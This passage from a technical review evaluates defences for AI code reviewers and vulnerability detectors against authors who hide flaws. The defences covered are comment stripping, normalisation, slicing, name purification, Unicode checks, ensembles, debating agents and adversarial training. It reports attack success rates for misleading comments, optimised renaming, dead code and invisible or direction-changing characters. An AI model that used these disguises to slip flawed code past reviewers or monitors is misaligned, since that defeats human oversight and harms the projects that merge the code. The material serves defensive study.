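    int fee = 5;
    if (order_total >= free_limit) fee = 0;
    return fee;
}
```

After normalisation, the model might receive this.

```c
int f1(int v1, int v2) {
    int v3 = 5;
    if (v1 >= v2) {
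        v3 = 0;
    }
    return v3;
}
```

The normaliser first parses the code, working out its grammatical structure, so that it can tell a comment from text that the program prints. Parsing loses no information, but it can fail on an isolated function that refers to things defined elsewhere.

Next it deletes the comment, which here removes the only sign of a possible bug. According to the comment, delivery is free *above* the limit, but the code also makes it free *at* the limit. A normaliser also has to keep the few comments that affect the program, such as the special comment in Go that decides whether the compiler includes a file.

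The lines between `#ifdef` and `#endif` are compiled only if the build defines `OLD_RATES`. Deleting them hides from the reviewer that another version of the function exists. The normaliser also has to use the project's real build settings. Otherwise it could delete code that ends up in the product, and the reviewer would never see it.

Replacing variable names with standard ones such as `v1` removes the effect of any renaming, but it also hides what the variables are for. A reviewer can't notice that a function called `check_password` never checks the password if it has been renamed `f1`. Names from outside the submitted code, such as those of library functions, have to stay the same.

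Uniform formatting loses the least information, but it does erase misleading indentation, which can reveal what a programmer meant to write. The normaliser also needs to track where each line came from, because the reviewer's comments have to point to lines in the original file.

A normaliser also makes edits that are supposed to preserve behaviour, and Hort and colleagues showed how often such edits fail to do so. If the normaliser is faulty, the reviewer will judge a different program from the one the project merges.

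### What happened when testers stripped comments and preprocessor lines

Sun and colleagues tried a partial version of this on their vulnerability detectors, removing comments and preprocessor lines but leaving names and ordinary code alone. On the three detectors with reported results, the success rates of the comment edit and both preprocessor edits fell to 0%. Edits that renamed identifiers or added code behind a condition that is never true survived.

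The surviving edits are enough to defeat the weakest detectors. When the attacker had direct access to CodeAstra, one of these edits alone flipped 97.5% of its detections. If that rate holds on stripped code, CodeAstra's complete resistance can't be above 2.5%. Stripping would help GPT-5-mini much more. The two surviving edits flipped 10.62% and 17.58% of its detections, so together they would flip between 17.58% and 28.2%. Its complete resistance would then rise from 56% to between 72% and 82%.

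Stripping also changed verdicts on unattacked code. This isn't surprising, since 57.0% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained preprocessor lines.

| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 5,000 | False alarms on sound functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,552 → 1,685 | 16.8% → 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1,121 → 1,179 | 11.0% → 9.6% |
| CodeAstra | 3,454 → 3,457 | 70.0% → 63.4% |
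| GPT-4o | not given | 36.2% → 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | not given | 54.4% → 56.2% |

Sun and colleagues count these shifts against the defence because they make the detector's behaviour less predictable. But for the three detectors with both figures, the gap between the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of sound functions flagged grew by about 1 to 7 percentage points. On this data, stripping seems to have done a little more good than harm. However, the false alarm figures come from only 500 functions, and the totals don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. CodeAstra's net gain of three detections could be the result of hundreds of changes that mostly cancelled out.

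A project that adopts stripping should therefore remeasure clean recall and false alarms on stripped code, because the old figures come from unstripped code.

### Why removing comments can make a reviewer worse

Thornton advises against stripping comments. In a test on four commercial models, overall detection was 93.2% with comments stripped and 92.5% with the misleading comments left in. DeepSeek Chat's rate fell from 93% to 89% with stripping, and Thornton concludes that stripping deprives weaker models of helpful context.

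The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Stripping the comments only returned DeepSeek to its score on the versions written without comments. Its four-point rise to 93% with misleading comments could easily have been chance, and if it was, the equal drop after stripping is not evidence of real damage.

The before and after figures also cover different mixes of programs. The percentages with comments stripped are consistent with 290 readings per model, which would result from testing two comment styles on all 100 programs and three more on the 30 easier ones. If that was the mix, the unstripped results would be about 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 94.4% for GPT-5.2 and 92.4% for DeepSeek. Stripping would then have changed them by roughly +1.4, +1.5 and −3.4 points, so the apparent improvement for the first two models, from 94.0% to 96.9% and from 91.9% to 95.9%, would be largely due to easier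 programs.

Still, Thornton's explanation is plausible. Comments can record things the code doesn't show, such as who may call a function or what the caller has already checked, and a reviewer can compare those claims with the code. DeepSeek found 92% of the vulnerabilities with accurate comments, 91% with neutral comments and 89% with no comments. Some of the accurate comments warned of the vulnerability outright. The differences are in the expected direction but too small to prove anything.

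Whether stripping comments is worthwhile probably depends on the attacker. It gains little against fixed, readable comments, which had little effect anyway. Optimised comments can do far more damage, so stripping them seems worth losing some context. Reading the code both with and without comments is a possible compromise.

### Telling the model to distrust comments

A simpler option is to leave the comments in and instruct the model to treat them all as untrusted and judge only the executable code. When Thornton tested this, the number of vulnerabilities that the five commercial models missed, despite having found them when there were no comments, fell from 14 with the ordinary instructions to 4.

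Different instructions, which made the models trace data through the program step by step, left 10 such misses. Thornton suggests that this fixed procedure stopped models from noticing unexpected problems, such as errors that depend on timing. That may be right, but a split of 4 to 10 could easily be chance (p is about 0.18, treating each miss as a coin toss). The same rough calculation gives about 0.03 for 4 against 14, so the warning probably did help.

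Thornton also searched the comments for suspicious wording, using about 30 fixed patterns, and warned the model when one matched. This recovered none of the 57 vulnerabilities that models had missed, whereas stripping the comments recovered 17. Most of the 57 misses seem to have had little to do with deception, so a warning about it was unlikely to help.

An instruction is much weaker protection than deletion, because the comment still reaches the model and may still influence it. The fall from 14 to 4 also doesn't show how well the instruction would work against an author who revises comments after each review. And a model told to be suspicious may raise more false alarms, which this test couldn't detect.

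### Keeping only the code relevant to a vulnerability

A more drastic approach discards everything except the part of the program where a vulnerability might be. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) does this with a code property graph, a map of a program that combines its syntax, the order in which its steps can run and how data moves between them.

The system uses two language models. The first reads the code and writes a search query for Joern, a static analysis tool that builds the graph. The query looks for a route by which data could reach a risky operation, such as a length that comes from outside the program and later determines how much memory the program writes to. Joern then collects the variables along this route and all the code that affects them into what is called a slice. The second model reads only the slice and labels it vulnerable or safe.

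In one example, an 85-line function became an 18-line slice. The average reduction ranged from 67.84% on PrimeVul to 90.93% on a set of larger, multi-function samples. Slices contain no comments, so comment edits can't reach the second model.

Lekssays and colleagues tested three other kinds of edit on FormAI, a set of C programs written by language models, and SVEN, a hand-checked collection based on real security fixes. The table shows the share of vulnerable samples that the system flagged.

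| Edit to the slice | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 45.0% | 95.3% |
| Function parameters renamed | 80.5% | 47.5% | 69.8% |
| Code added that never runs | 80.0% | 32.5% | 62.8% |
| Code moved into a separate function | 80.0% | 67.5% | 86.8% |

They describe the system as robust, and its accuracy never fell by more than about six points. But accuracy hides what happened on SVEN. Adding code that never runs cut recall from 95.3% to 62.8%, and yet accuracy went *up*, from 60.2% to 62.2%. The system had been flagging about 75% of the sound functions too, and the edit lowered that to about 37%. It became less inclined to flag anything, which is just what an author with something to hide would want. (The PrimeVul results come from only 40 vulnerable functions, so the drop there is a matter of five functions.)

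A bigger problem with the test is that the researchers edited the slices, whereas a real author edits the source before it is sliced. The test therefore doesn't measure two possible effects. Slicing might discard the added code, in which case these results make the system look weaker than it is. But the first model reads the full source, including the author's names and comments, and a misleading name or comment could make it search in the wrong place.

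Bad queries are fairly common even without an attacker. Three security experts examined 50 of them. Of the 25 from cases the system had labelled correctly, 76% matched the vulnerability and found a meaningful route. Of the 25 from cases it had labelled wrongly, 40% searched for a different type of weakness and 32% missed essential context. If the slice leaves out the flaw, the second model cannot find it.

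The method is also limited to a few kinds of memory error and can't handle flaws that depend on timing or on the system's intended design. On 57 vulnerabilities published in 2025, each paired with its fix, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLMxCPG is therefore better evidence that slicing can reduce the author's influence than that slicing produces a dependable reviewer.

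### Replacing suspicious names

Replacing names with standard ones like `v1` discards good names along with bad ones. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents EP-Shield, which tries to replace only the names that look wrong. EP-Shield relies on the observation that most renaming attacks produce names no programmer would choose. When GPT-4 rated the naturalness of code altered by these attacks from 1 to 5, most samples scored 1 or 2.

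The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on GPT-4's ratings and corrections to score code for naturalness and rewrite it with names that fit what the code does. They then tested whether the rewriting restored the correct verdict after an attack had changed it. The last column shows results for RNNS, the renaming attack by Zhang and colleagues, which wasn't used in training.

| Detector | Correct verdict restored, four known attacks | Correct verdict restored, RNNS |
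|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.93% | 99.50% |
| CodeGPT | 93.39% | 97.34% |
| PLBART | 87.24% | 87.32% |

The false-alarm rate depends on how strict the naturalness check is. If the check treats scores of 2 or less as suspicious, it wrongly flags 3.91% of ordinary code from the vulnerability dataset. Raising the cut-off to 4 increases that to 62.27%, because a lot of real code has mediocre names.

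These results are good, but the task was easy. The three detectors are small, older models that classified about 99% of the unaltered programs correctly, far more than detectors manage on realistic code. Mu and colleagues also dropped examples from the rewriting data when GPT-4's correction had failed to restore the verdict. They trained on half of the remaining data and tested on the other half, so the test may be missing the hardest cases.

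An adaptive attacker would be an even harder test, because EP-Shield looks for unnatural names and a natural name can also mislead. Even among the existing attacks, which weren't designed to evade this check, about 10% of the altered programs scored 4 or 5 in one combination of attack and detector. The rewriting model also processes text that the code's author wrote, and could itself choose a reassuring name for a harmful function. Since the researchers measured success by the detector's verdict, their figures wouldn't show whether a rewrite had changed what the program does.

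### Characters that look different from what the compiler reads

The person, the compiler and the model don't always see the same text, although everything so far assumes they do. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that control text direction, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed that placing these characters in comments and text strings can make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A check that looks like active code to a person may be part of a comment.

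The researchers notified 19 affected organisations, starting on 25 July 2021, and kept the problem secret for 99 days so that the organisations could prepare fixes. Nine committed to a patch. On 31 October, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on files containing such characters.

The protections that followed differ between tools. GitHub and Bitbucket make the direction characters visible, while GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code also mark possible look-alike letters. The Rust compiler reports an error, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns by default. The Java team declined to change the language, arguing that this was a job for code editors.

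When GitHub searched over a billion changes for suspicious direction characters, it found only 7,444 matches, fewer than one in every 100,000 changes. Although 98.8% of the matches were harmless, false alarms shouldn't deter projects from scanning, because at that rate, checking matches by hand would take most projects very little time.

Look-alike letters need a separate check. A Cyrillic letter can look identical to a Latin one, so two functions can appear to share a name. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (May 2025) describes how a contributor to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike as a demonstration. No human reviewer or automated check noticed. The project now rejects any character outside plain English text unless it is on a short approved list or in an approved file. This works well for code written almost entirely in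 English, but would be a nuisance for a project with comments in Hindi or Japanese.

A language model receives the characters, not their appearance on screen, so it may be harder to fool with reordered text than a person is. Invisible text creates the opposite problem, because the model can read what a person can't see. GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden text in May 2025, noting that such text can be interpreted differently "especially by AI".

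Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports that researchers found malware encoded in invisible characters in early March 2026, and that investigators traced hundreds of compromised open-source components to the same campaign, GlassWorm. For tool makers, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives guidance on source code, and the consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) specifies ways to detect suspicious text.

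These checks should run on the original file, before any stripping. If a normaliser silently deletes a comment containing direction characters, the AI reviewer gets clean code while the human reviewer still sees the deceptive version.

### Which edits a fixed rule can cancel

A correct normaliser can completely undo changes to spacing, ordinary comments and local variable names. It can also remove sections that the build discards and code behind a plainly false condition, such as `if (0)`. Sun and colleagues' stripping left code behind such conditions in place, but a compiler can usually recognise it and a normaliser could do the same.

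No program can determine in every case whether code is inactive. Whether a branch can ever run may depend on a long calculation or on data from elsewhere. Standardising code structure has the same limit. A rule can turn every simple `for` loop into a `while` loop, but no procedure can convert all programs that behave alike into one standard form, so an author can always write the same behaviour in a way that the rules don't cover.

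Some of the author's text has to stay because the program uses it, including messages it prints and names that other files or libraries rely on. A pull request's description isn't part of the program, so a project can withhold it from the reviewer. But then the reviewer can't check whether the change does what the author says.

Normalisation also does not counter edits that change behaviour. The revised code that got past Claude Sonnet 5 would still be exploitable after normalisation, and the reviewer would have to recognise the vulnerability from what the code does.

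## Defence by combining several readings or reviewers

Normalisation can't remove everything an author might use to mislead a reviewer, and a model that reads the code only once may still misjudge it. A project can instead combine several verdicts on the same code, which is called an ensemble. There are four main ways to do this.

- One model reads several slightly altered copies of the code, and the majority verdict wins.
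- One model reads the code in two forms, such as with and without comments, and a flag from either reading counts.
- Several different models read the same code, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts.
- Several AI agents read the code, argue about it and settle on one verdict.

### What three independent reviewers could achieve

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound changes, and that their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote misses a defect when at least two reviewers miss it. Exactly two miss it 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time, and all three miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so the vote misses 10.4% of defects. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

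| Rule | Defects missed | False alarms on sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Block if any of the three objects | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If 10 of 1,000 changes contain a defect, blocking on any objection will stop about 268 sound changes, compared with 28 for the majority vote. Maintainers who check that many false alarms may stop taking objections seriously, which would remove most of the benefit of the low miss rate.

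A hostile author can make majority voting less reliable than a single reviewer. If a disguise raises the miss rate of three independent reviewers to 60% each, a majority vote misses 64.8%. Blocking the change if any reviewer objects lowers the miss rate to 21.6%, because the disguise then has to fool all three. After the edits that Sun and colleagues tested, most of their detectors missed far more than 60% of the vulnerabilities, so a majority vote among them would probably have done worse than a single detector.

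### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Real reviewers' errors aren't independent. Suppose 10% of defects fool all three reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of defects overall. If any objection blocks a change, 10.1% of defects get through, compared with 0.8% if all errors were independent. With a majority vote, 13.1% get through. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring either figure below 10%.

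Language models learn from much of the same public text and code, and some are built from others, so they are likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially accurate models and models with shared characteristics. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Such figures don't carry over directly to code review, because when there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong reviewers always agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same code.

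*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this kind of overlap, though on a text-labelling task. It calculates how many independent reviewers a panel is equivalent to from the panel's size, k, and the average correlation between two members' errors, ρ.

```
effective number = k ÷ ( 1 + (k − 1) × ρ )
```

The panel of nine models, with a correlation of 0.391, was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. At the same correlation, three reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

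A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting has no way to identify which one.

*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) found something similar with code. Its ensemble of ten models flagged a vulnerability only if at least six agreed. Most of the models were better than the ensemble at detecting vulnerabilities, including nine of the ten in one test. The ensemble beat seven of the ten at recognising fixed code. A strict agreement rule would be expected to have this effect, since it reduces false alarms but misses more vulnerabilities.

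Other researchers emphasise that different readings catch different vulnerabilities. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that some models often miss vulnerable samples that others catch. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compares models that read raw code, a tree of its grammatical structure, or a map of the order in which its steps can run. The raw-code model caught vulnerabilities that the others missed, but also raised more false alarms.

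Two reviewers can catch different vulnerabilities without having complementary skills. If each flags half of all code at random, they will catch different vulnerabilities and together flag 75% of the vulnerable code, but also 75% of the sound code. A test therefore has to include both vulnerable and sound code to show that an ensemble helps.

A deliberate attack makes shared mistakes more likely, because the attacker can look for a disguise that works on several models, as Sun and colleagues' transferred text did. But transfer was uneven, and one edit that flipped nearly all of Llama's detections flipped fewer than 1% of StarCoder2's. That is a good reason to mix model families, provided one model's objection is enough to block a merge. Mixing different kinds of check may also help. When Gong and colleagues retested 33 earlier successful attacks against five defences, each was caught by at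 least one defence, but no single defence caught them all.

### Voting over randomly renamed copies

A disguise that depends on exact wording might stop working after a small random change. Randomised smoothing therefore makes several randomly changed copies of the input and takes the majority verdict. Sun and colleagues adapted a version designed to protect chatbots from manipulative prompts. They made five copies of each function, replaced up to two randomly chosen names in each copy with random ones, and took the detector's majority verdict across the copies. They tested this defence against variable names optimised directly on each detector.

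| Detector | Attack success, one reading | Attack success, vote over five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.49% | 34.57% |
| CodeAstra | 85.41% | 82.71% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.27% | 14.63% |

The vote lowered attack success by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. According to Sun and colleagues, an optimised name is robust to small random changes, so the copies still contain enough of the misleading signal to fool the detector.

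A simpler reason may be that most copies probably still contained the optimised name. If a function has ten names and each copy replaces two at random, each name disappears from a fifth of the copies on average. The chance that it disappears from at least three of the five copies is about 6%. So even if removing the name always restored the correct verdict, the vote would undo only about 6% of the successful attacks on such a function. With five names, the figure would be about 32%.

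Replacing more names would remove the optimised name more often, but Sun and colleagues' earlier comparison showed that random names can also hide vulnerabilities. Normalising every local name would remove the attacker's choice completely, without the need for a vote. Renaming does not change misleading comments, which would appear in all five copies.

The researchers don't report how the vote affected clean recall or false alarms. They tested it only with names optimised against a single reading, so a code author who prepared names with the vote in mind might mislead it more often.

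An older experiment with small models also found little benefit from voting. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) used a majority vote over altered copies of the input to correct ordinary mistakes in defect prediction. The vote corrected 1.47% of the wrong predictions, while a method that looked for the misleading part of the input and changed it corrected 20.92%.

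Having a model read the same code several times and taking a vote probably wouldn't help much either. A vote can average out random errors, but the earlier test with GPT-4o suggests that most of these errors are systematic.

### Reading the code with and without comments

Thornton tested having a model read each program once with its comments and once without, counting a flag from either reading. Unlike voting, this guarantees that no comment can undo a flag raised on the version without comments. The guarantee covers only comments, because misleading names and inactive code appear in both versions.

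Thornton reports that, across four commercial models, this double reading detected 96.1% of vulnerabilities, compared with 92.5% for one reading with misleading comments. It recovered 20 of 57 earlier misses (35%) and cost twice as much. A single reading with the comments removed recovered 17 of the 57, so the extra reading added little on that measure.

The gain is probably smaller than it appears from those percentages. The double reading improved detection by about 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.1 for DeepSeek Chat over the previous section's baselines, which adjust for the easier mix of programs.

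Even this gain may not have come from removing the comments. Counting a flag from either of two readings can only raise detection, and a second reading of the same text might have caught some of the recovered vulnerabilities. Thornton didn't test that or measure false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of sound changes would wrongly flag 19% after two independent readings, though the figure would probably be lower for two readings by the same model, because they would share more of their mistakes.

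A project could do the same with a pull request's description. Melo and colleagues found that GLM-5 often rejected code under one description after approving it under another, so a second reading without the description might catch some deceptions. They didn't test this as a defence.

### Agents that argue about the code

The last approach lets reviewers respond to each other's reasons before they decide. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) set up a mock court called VulTrial. One agent acts as a security researcher and lists possible vulnerabilities. A second plays the code's author and disputes or accepts each one, a third summarises the arguments, and a fourth gives the verdict. All four run on the same base model.

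The test used 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, each paired with its fixed version. With GPT-4o, the court judged both versions correctly in 18.62% of pairs, compared with 9.20% for a single agent. But it also got both versions wrong in more pairs than the single agent did.

| Set-up | Pairs correct | Pairs backwards | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
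| One GPT-4o agent | 40 | 29 | 19% | 17% |
| Mock court, GPT-4o | 81 | 50 | 60% | 53% |
| Mock court, GPT-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 25% | 23% |

Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the backwards pairs from the correct ones, which leaves 31 for the GPT-4o court and 11 for the single agent. The court did somewhat better, but most of its extra detections came with extra false alarms, and it cost about four times as much to run. The GPT-3.5 court got 68 pairs correct and 62 backwards, which is about what guessing would produce, so it looks cost-effective only if one ignores the backwards pairs.

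More rounds of debate didn't help. In a version with a specially trained summarising agent, the share of correct pairs fell from 22.07% after one round to 18.62% after three. The security researcher agent often withdrew a vulnerability after the author agent disputed it, and the author agent became more willing to accept the ones that remained.

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, present ReasonVul, which uses three agents built on different models. One checks the code against secure-coding rules, another compares it with a similar past vulnerability, and the third starts from a possible attack and looks for code that would allow it. If they disagree, they debate for up to two rounds. ReasonVul got 40.00% of the PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 22.07% for VulTrial in the same study. It flagged about 80% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the fixed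 ones. That gap is much wider than the mock court's, but ReasonVul still raised a lot of false alarms.

Debate seems to account for part of this gain. On a separate validation set, the agents got 21.67% of pairs right by majority vote and 30.42% after two rounds of debate. Peng and colleagues also report a far larger advantage, with debate correctly settling 389 of 542 disagreements and majority vote settling only 49.

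That last figure doesn't fit the paper's other counts. Working separately, the three agents flagged 283, 293 and 270 of the 435 vulnerable functions, and all three flagged 133 of them. The remaining 447 flags fall on at most 302 functions, with no more than two flags each, so exactly two agents must have flagged at least 145 functions. A majority vote would have classified all of those correctly. The validation result is therefore a better guide to what debate adds.

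Neither study tested the agents on code altered to mislead them, so the agents' gains in accuracy are not evidence of robustness. Using different models might make ReasonVul harder to fool than VulTrial, but that would need to be tested on altered code.

Some of ReasonVul's rules could help a hostile author. If all three agents initially clear the code, they don't debate it. If they still disagree after two rounds of debate, the system labels the code benign, so an edit that keeps one agent convinced the code is safe can be enough. Peng and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and it raised the share of correct pairs by 4.14 points compared with settling deadlocks by majority vote. For code from an untrusted author, sending deadlocks to a person would be safer.

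The order of checks also matters. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a system for finding vulnerabilities that uses VulTrial as one stage. In the intended deployment, only functions that VulTrial's mock court flags go on to further investigation. If an edit misled the court into judging a vulnerable function safe, the later stage would never examine it.

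## Defence by training on altered code

Adversarial training changes the model itself, unlike normalisation and ensembles. The developer alters training examples in ways that mislead the model, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on the altered examples, so that it learns to classify a vulnerable function as vulnerable regardless of its comments and variable names.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls training on altered code the primary defence against disguised code, but warns that it can make a model worse on ordinary code or fail against new kinds of disguise. Sun and colleagues found both problems when they trained a vulnerability detector this way.

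### Training against the worst edit

The usual way to write the goal of adversarial training is as a minimum over a maximum.

```
minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of L( f_θ( t(x) ), y ) ]
```

- θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
- x is a piece of code from the training set, and y is its correct label.
- T is the set of permitted edits, and t(x) is the code after one of them.
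- f_θ(t(x)) is the model's verdict on the edited code.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the verdict gets further from the correct label.

For each piece of code, the developer looks for the permitted edit that misleads the model most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss on the edited code. A different edit may then mislead the model most, so the developer has to search again.

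Adding randomly altered examples to the training data takes less computation than adversarial training, but it replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random edits. Suppose a model assigns a vulnerable function a 90% probability of being vulnerable under 999 of 1,000 permitted edits, and a 5% probability under the last one. With a standard loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label), the loss is about 0.105 for each of the 999 edits and 3.0 for the last, so the average is 0.108. Correcting the error on the last edit would lower the average by only 0.003, so training on random edits provides almost no incentive to correct it. Adversarial training targets the 3.0 loss directly.

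In practice, T is too large to search completely, so the developer trains against the worst edits the search finds. The edits must also preserve behaviour, and Hort and colleagues showed how often published edits don't. If an edit accidentally removes a flaw but the code is still labelled "vulnerable", the model learns to flag sound code.

### The test on Llama 3.1 8B

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The training data contained vulnerable functions in their original form, copies of them altered with each of the five kinds of edit, and 500 sound functions. The researchers then searched for new misleading texts directly on the retrained model and tested them on functions it hadn't seen in training.

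| Edit | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Section that the preprocessor discards | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Unused preprocessor definition | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Code behind a condition that is never true | 86.66% | 68.20% |

Training on altered code nearly eliminated two of the weaknesses but made renaming about twice as effective as an attack. Because an author needs only one edit that works, complete resistance rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%. Recall on unaltered code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%.

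Out of 1,000 vulnerable functions, the original model would flag about 310 in ordinary code but essentially none under attack. The retrained model would flag about 247 in ordinary code and about 10 under attack. Retraining therefore loses about 63 detections on ordinary code and gains about 10 on code from an author who can search for the text that best misleads the model.

The near-zero rates may also overstate how well the defence works. The description of the training data mentions altered copies of vulnerable functions but none of sound ones, so the model could have learned to treat any comment or preprocessor section of this type as a sign of a vulnerability. That would stop the attack without teaching the model anything about the flaw, and would also make it flag sound code with similar text. It might also explain the lower clean recall, since code without such text would look safer.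 The false alarm rate after training would help settle this, but the researchers don't report it.

The reason renaming became so much more effective is less clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more sensitive to variable names. It may also be that the first search performed poorly, making its 43.49% success rate too low. When they repeated that search with different sample functions, the success rate averaged 31.1%, plus or minus 11.3 points, so results vary a lot between searches. The 46-point rise is still too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, though it comes from a single search on the retrained model.

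Training could be more useful alongside normalisation. If a normaliser removed the author's choice of variable names, complete resistance would be between 15% and 32%, based on the other four success rates and assuming that the retrained model behaves the same way on code with standard names. That would be a real improvement on 3.88%, but the model would still lose most detections. A developer might also do better by training all the weights and repeating the search throughout training, since this attempt used fairly little compute.

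### Why the attack has to be repeated after training

If Sun and colleagues had tested the retrained model only on the texts they had prepared for the original one, they might have missed the renaming problem. Those texts test whether the model has learned to handle examples like the ones it trained on, but a real author would look for a weakness in the model now in use.

In a 2023 study, Tian and colleagues retrained their models on examples from CODA, their method of renaming and restructuring code. The retrained models corrected 73.95% of the errors that CODA had caused on other code, and 62.19% and 65.67% of the errors caused by two other methods. Accuracy on unaltered code changed by less than one percentage point. But the original models had made these errors, and the researchers didn't search for new ones in the retrained models. The correction rates are also averages over five tasks,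 and on vulnerability detection alone, the three retrained models corrected only 34% to 53% of the errors CODA had caused.

Zhang and colleagues used their own renaming method to attack three CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had already put through adversarial training. ALERT is an earlier renaming attack.

| Task | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, adversarially trained model |
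|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicated code | 46.50% | 12.90% |
| Identifying the author | 73.39% | 51.88% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 69.18% | 95.37% |

The models trained on altered code did better on two tasks and much worse on vulnerability detection. Different teams trained the two sets of models, so training on altered code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the attack succeeded against this detector 95% of the time, so training on one method's names gave it little protection against another's, even though both methods only rename variables.

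### Edits that the training left out

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested whether the benefit of training on altered code carries over to different kinds of edit. They used six small models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and 11 behaviour-preserving edits, such as renaming a function or moving its code into a separate function. They applied one edit to the test code and either no edit, the same edit or a different edit to the training code. They repeated this for every pairing.

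The table shows how much each model's score fell, on average, from its score on unedited code. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

| Edit in the training code | Accuracy on CodeXGLUE | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same as in the test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different from the test | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

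Training on the edit used in the test recovered 69.0% of the loss on the first dataset and 66.2% on the second, averaged over the models. Training on a different edit made the losses 30.2% and 77.5% larger. The 77.5% seems to be an average of each model's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to models that had lost almost nothing. The average loss itself grew by about a third. Training on a random mix of all the edits except the tested one recovered part of the loss. Some edits in the mix resembled the tested one, for example because both added a comment.

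On CodeXGLUE, models trained on code with one type of edit and tested on code with another flagged 2.3 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions than they did on unedited code, but also 5.3 points more of the non-vulnerable ones. Recall measures only the first change, so reporting it alone would have hidden the rise in false positives.

These losses are small because nobody chose the edits to mislead a particular model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how narrowly models learn from altered examples than of how much an attacker could achieve. The models are also far smaller than current ones, but the uneven results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that larger models can have the same problem.

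A more varied training set may help. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) describes using a language model to restructure vulnerable functions without removing the flaw, and to write new vulnerable functions. Both kinds of example improved the classifiers, and a mixture worked best. But better scores on ordinary test code don't show that a classifier will resist an author who searches for ways to hide a flaw from it.

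Adding altered copies of functions to the training data also repeats any wrong labels. Risse and Böhme checked 100 CodeXGLUE functions labelled vulnerable and judged that 68 were vulnerable and 23 weren't, leaving nine undecided. Ding and colleagues found a much smaller share of labels correct in the same dataset, so careful reviewers disagree about how many labels are wrong.

### Training the model to compare versions

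Contrastive training uses pairs of examples to teach a model to represent two pieces of code similarly if they belong together and differently if they don't. For robustness, a function and its renamed copy belong together, while a vulnerable function and its fixed version don't. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions for other purposes, which group related types of vulnerability or help a model apply its knowledge to code from a new source.

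When Zhang and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on examples from their own attack, the attack's success rate on vulnerability detection fell from 69.18% to 40.46%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 63.76% to 65.14%. The gain is useful, but the training and the attack used the same renaming method, which is the easiest case for the defence.

Li, Qi and colleagues credit UniXcoder's contrastive pre-training for its very small average loss in their test. But in Risse and Böhme's experiment, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points of accuracy on CodeXGLUE, the most of the six models, so contrastive pre-training doesn't reliably make a model robust.

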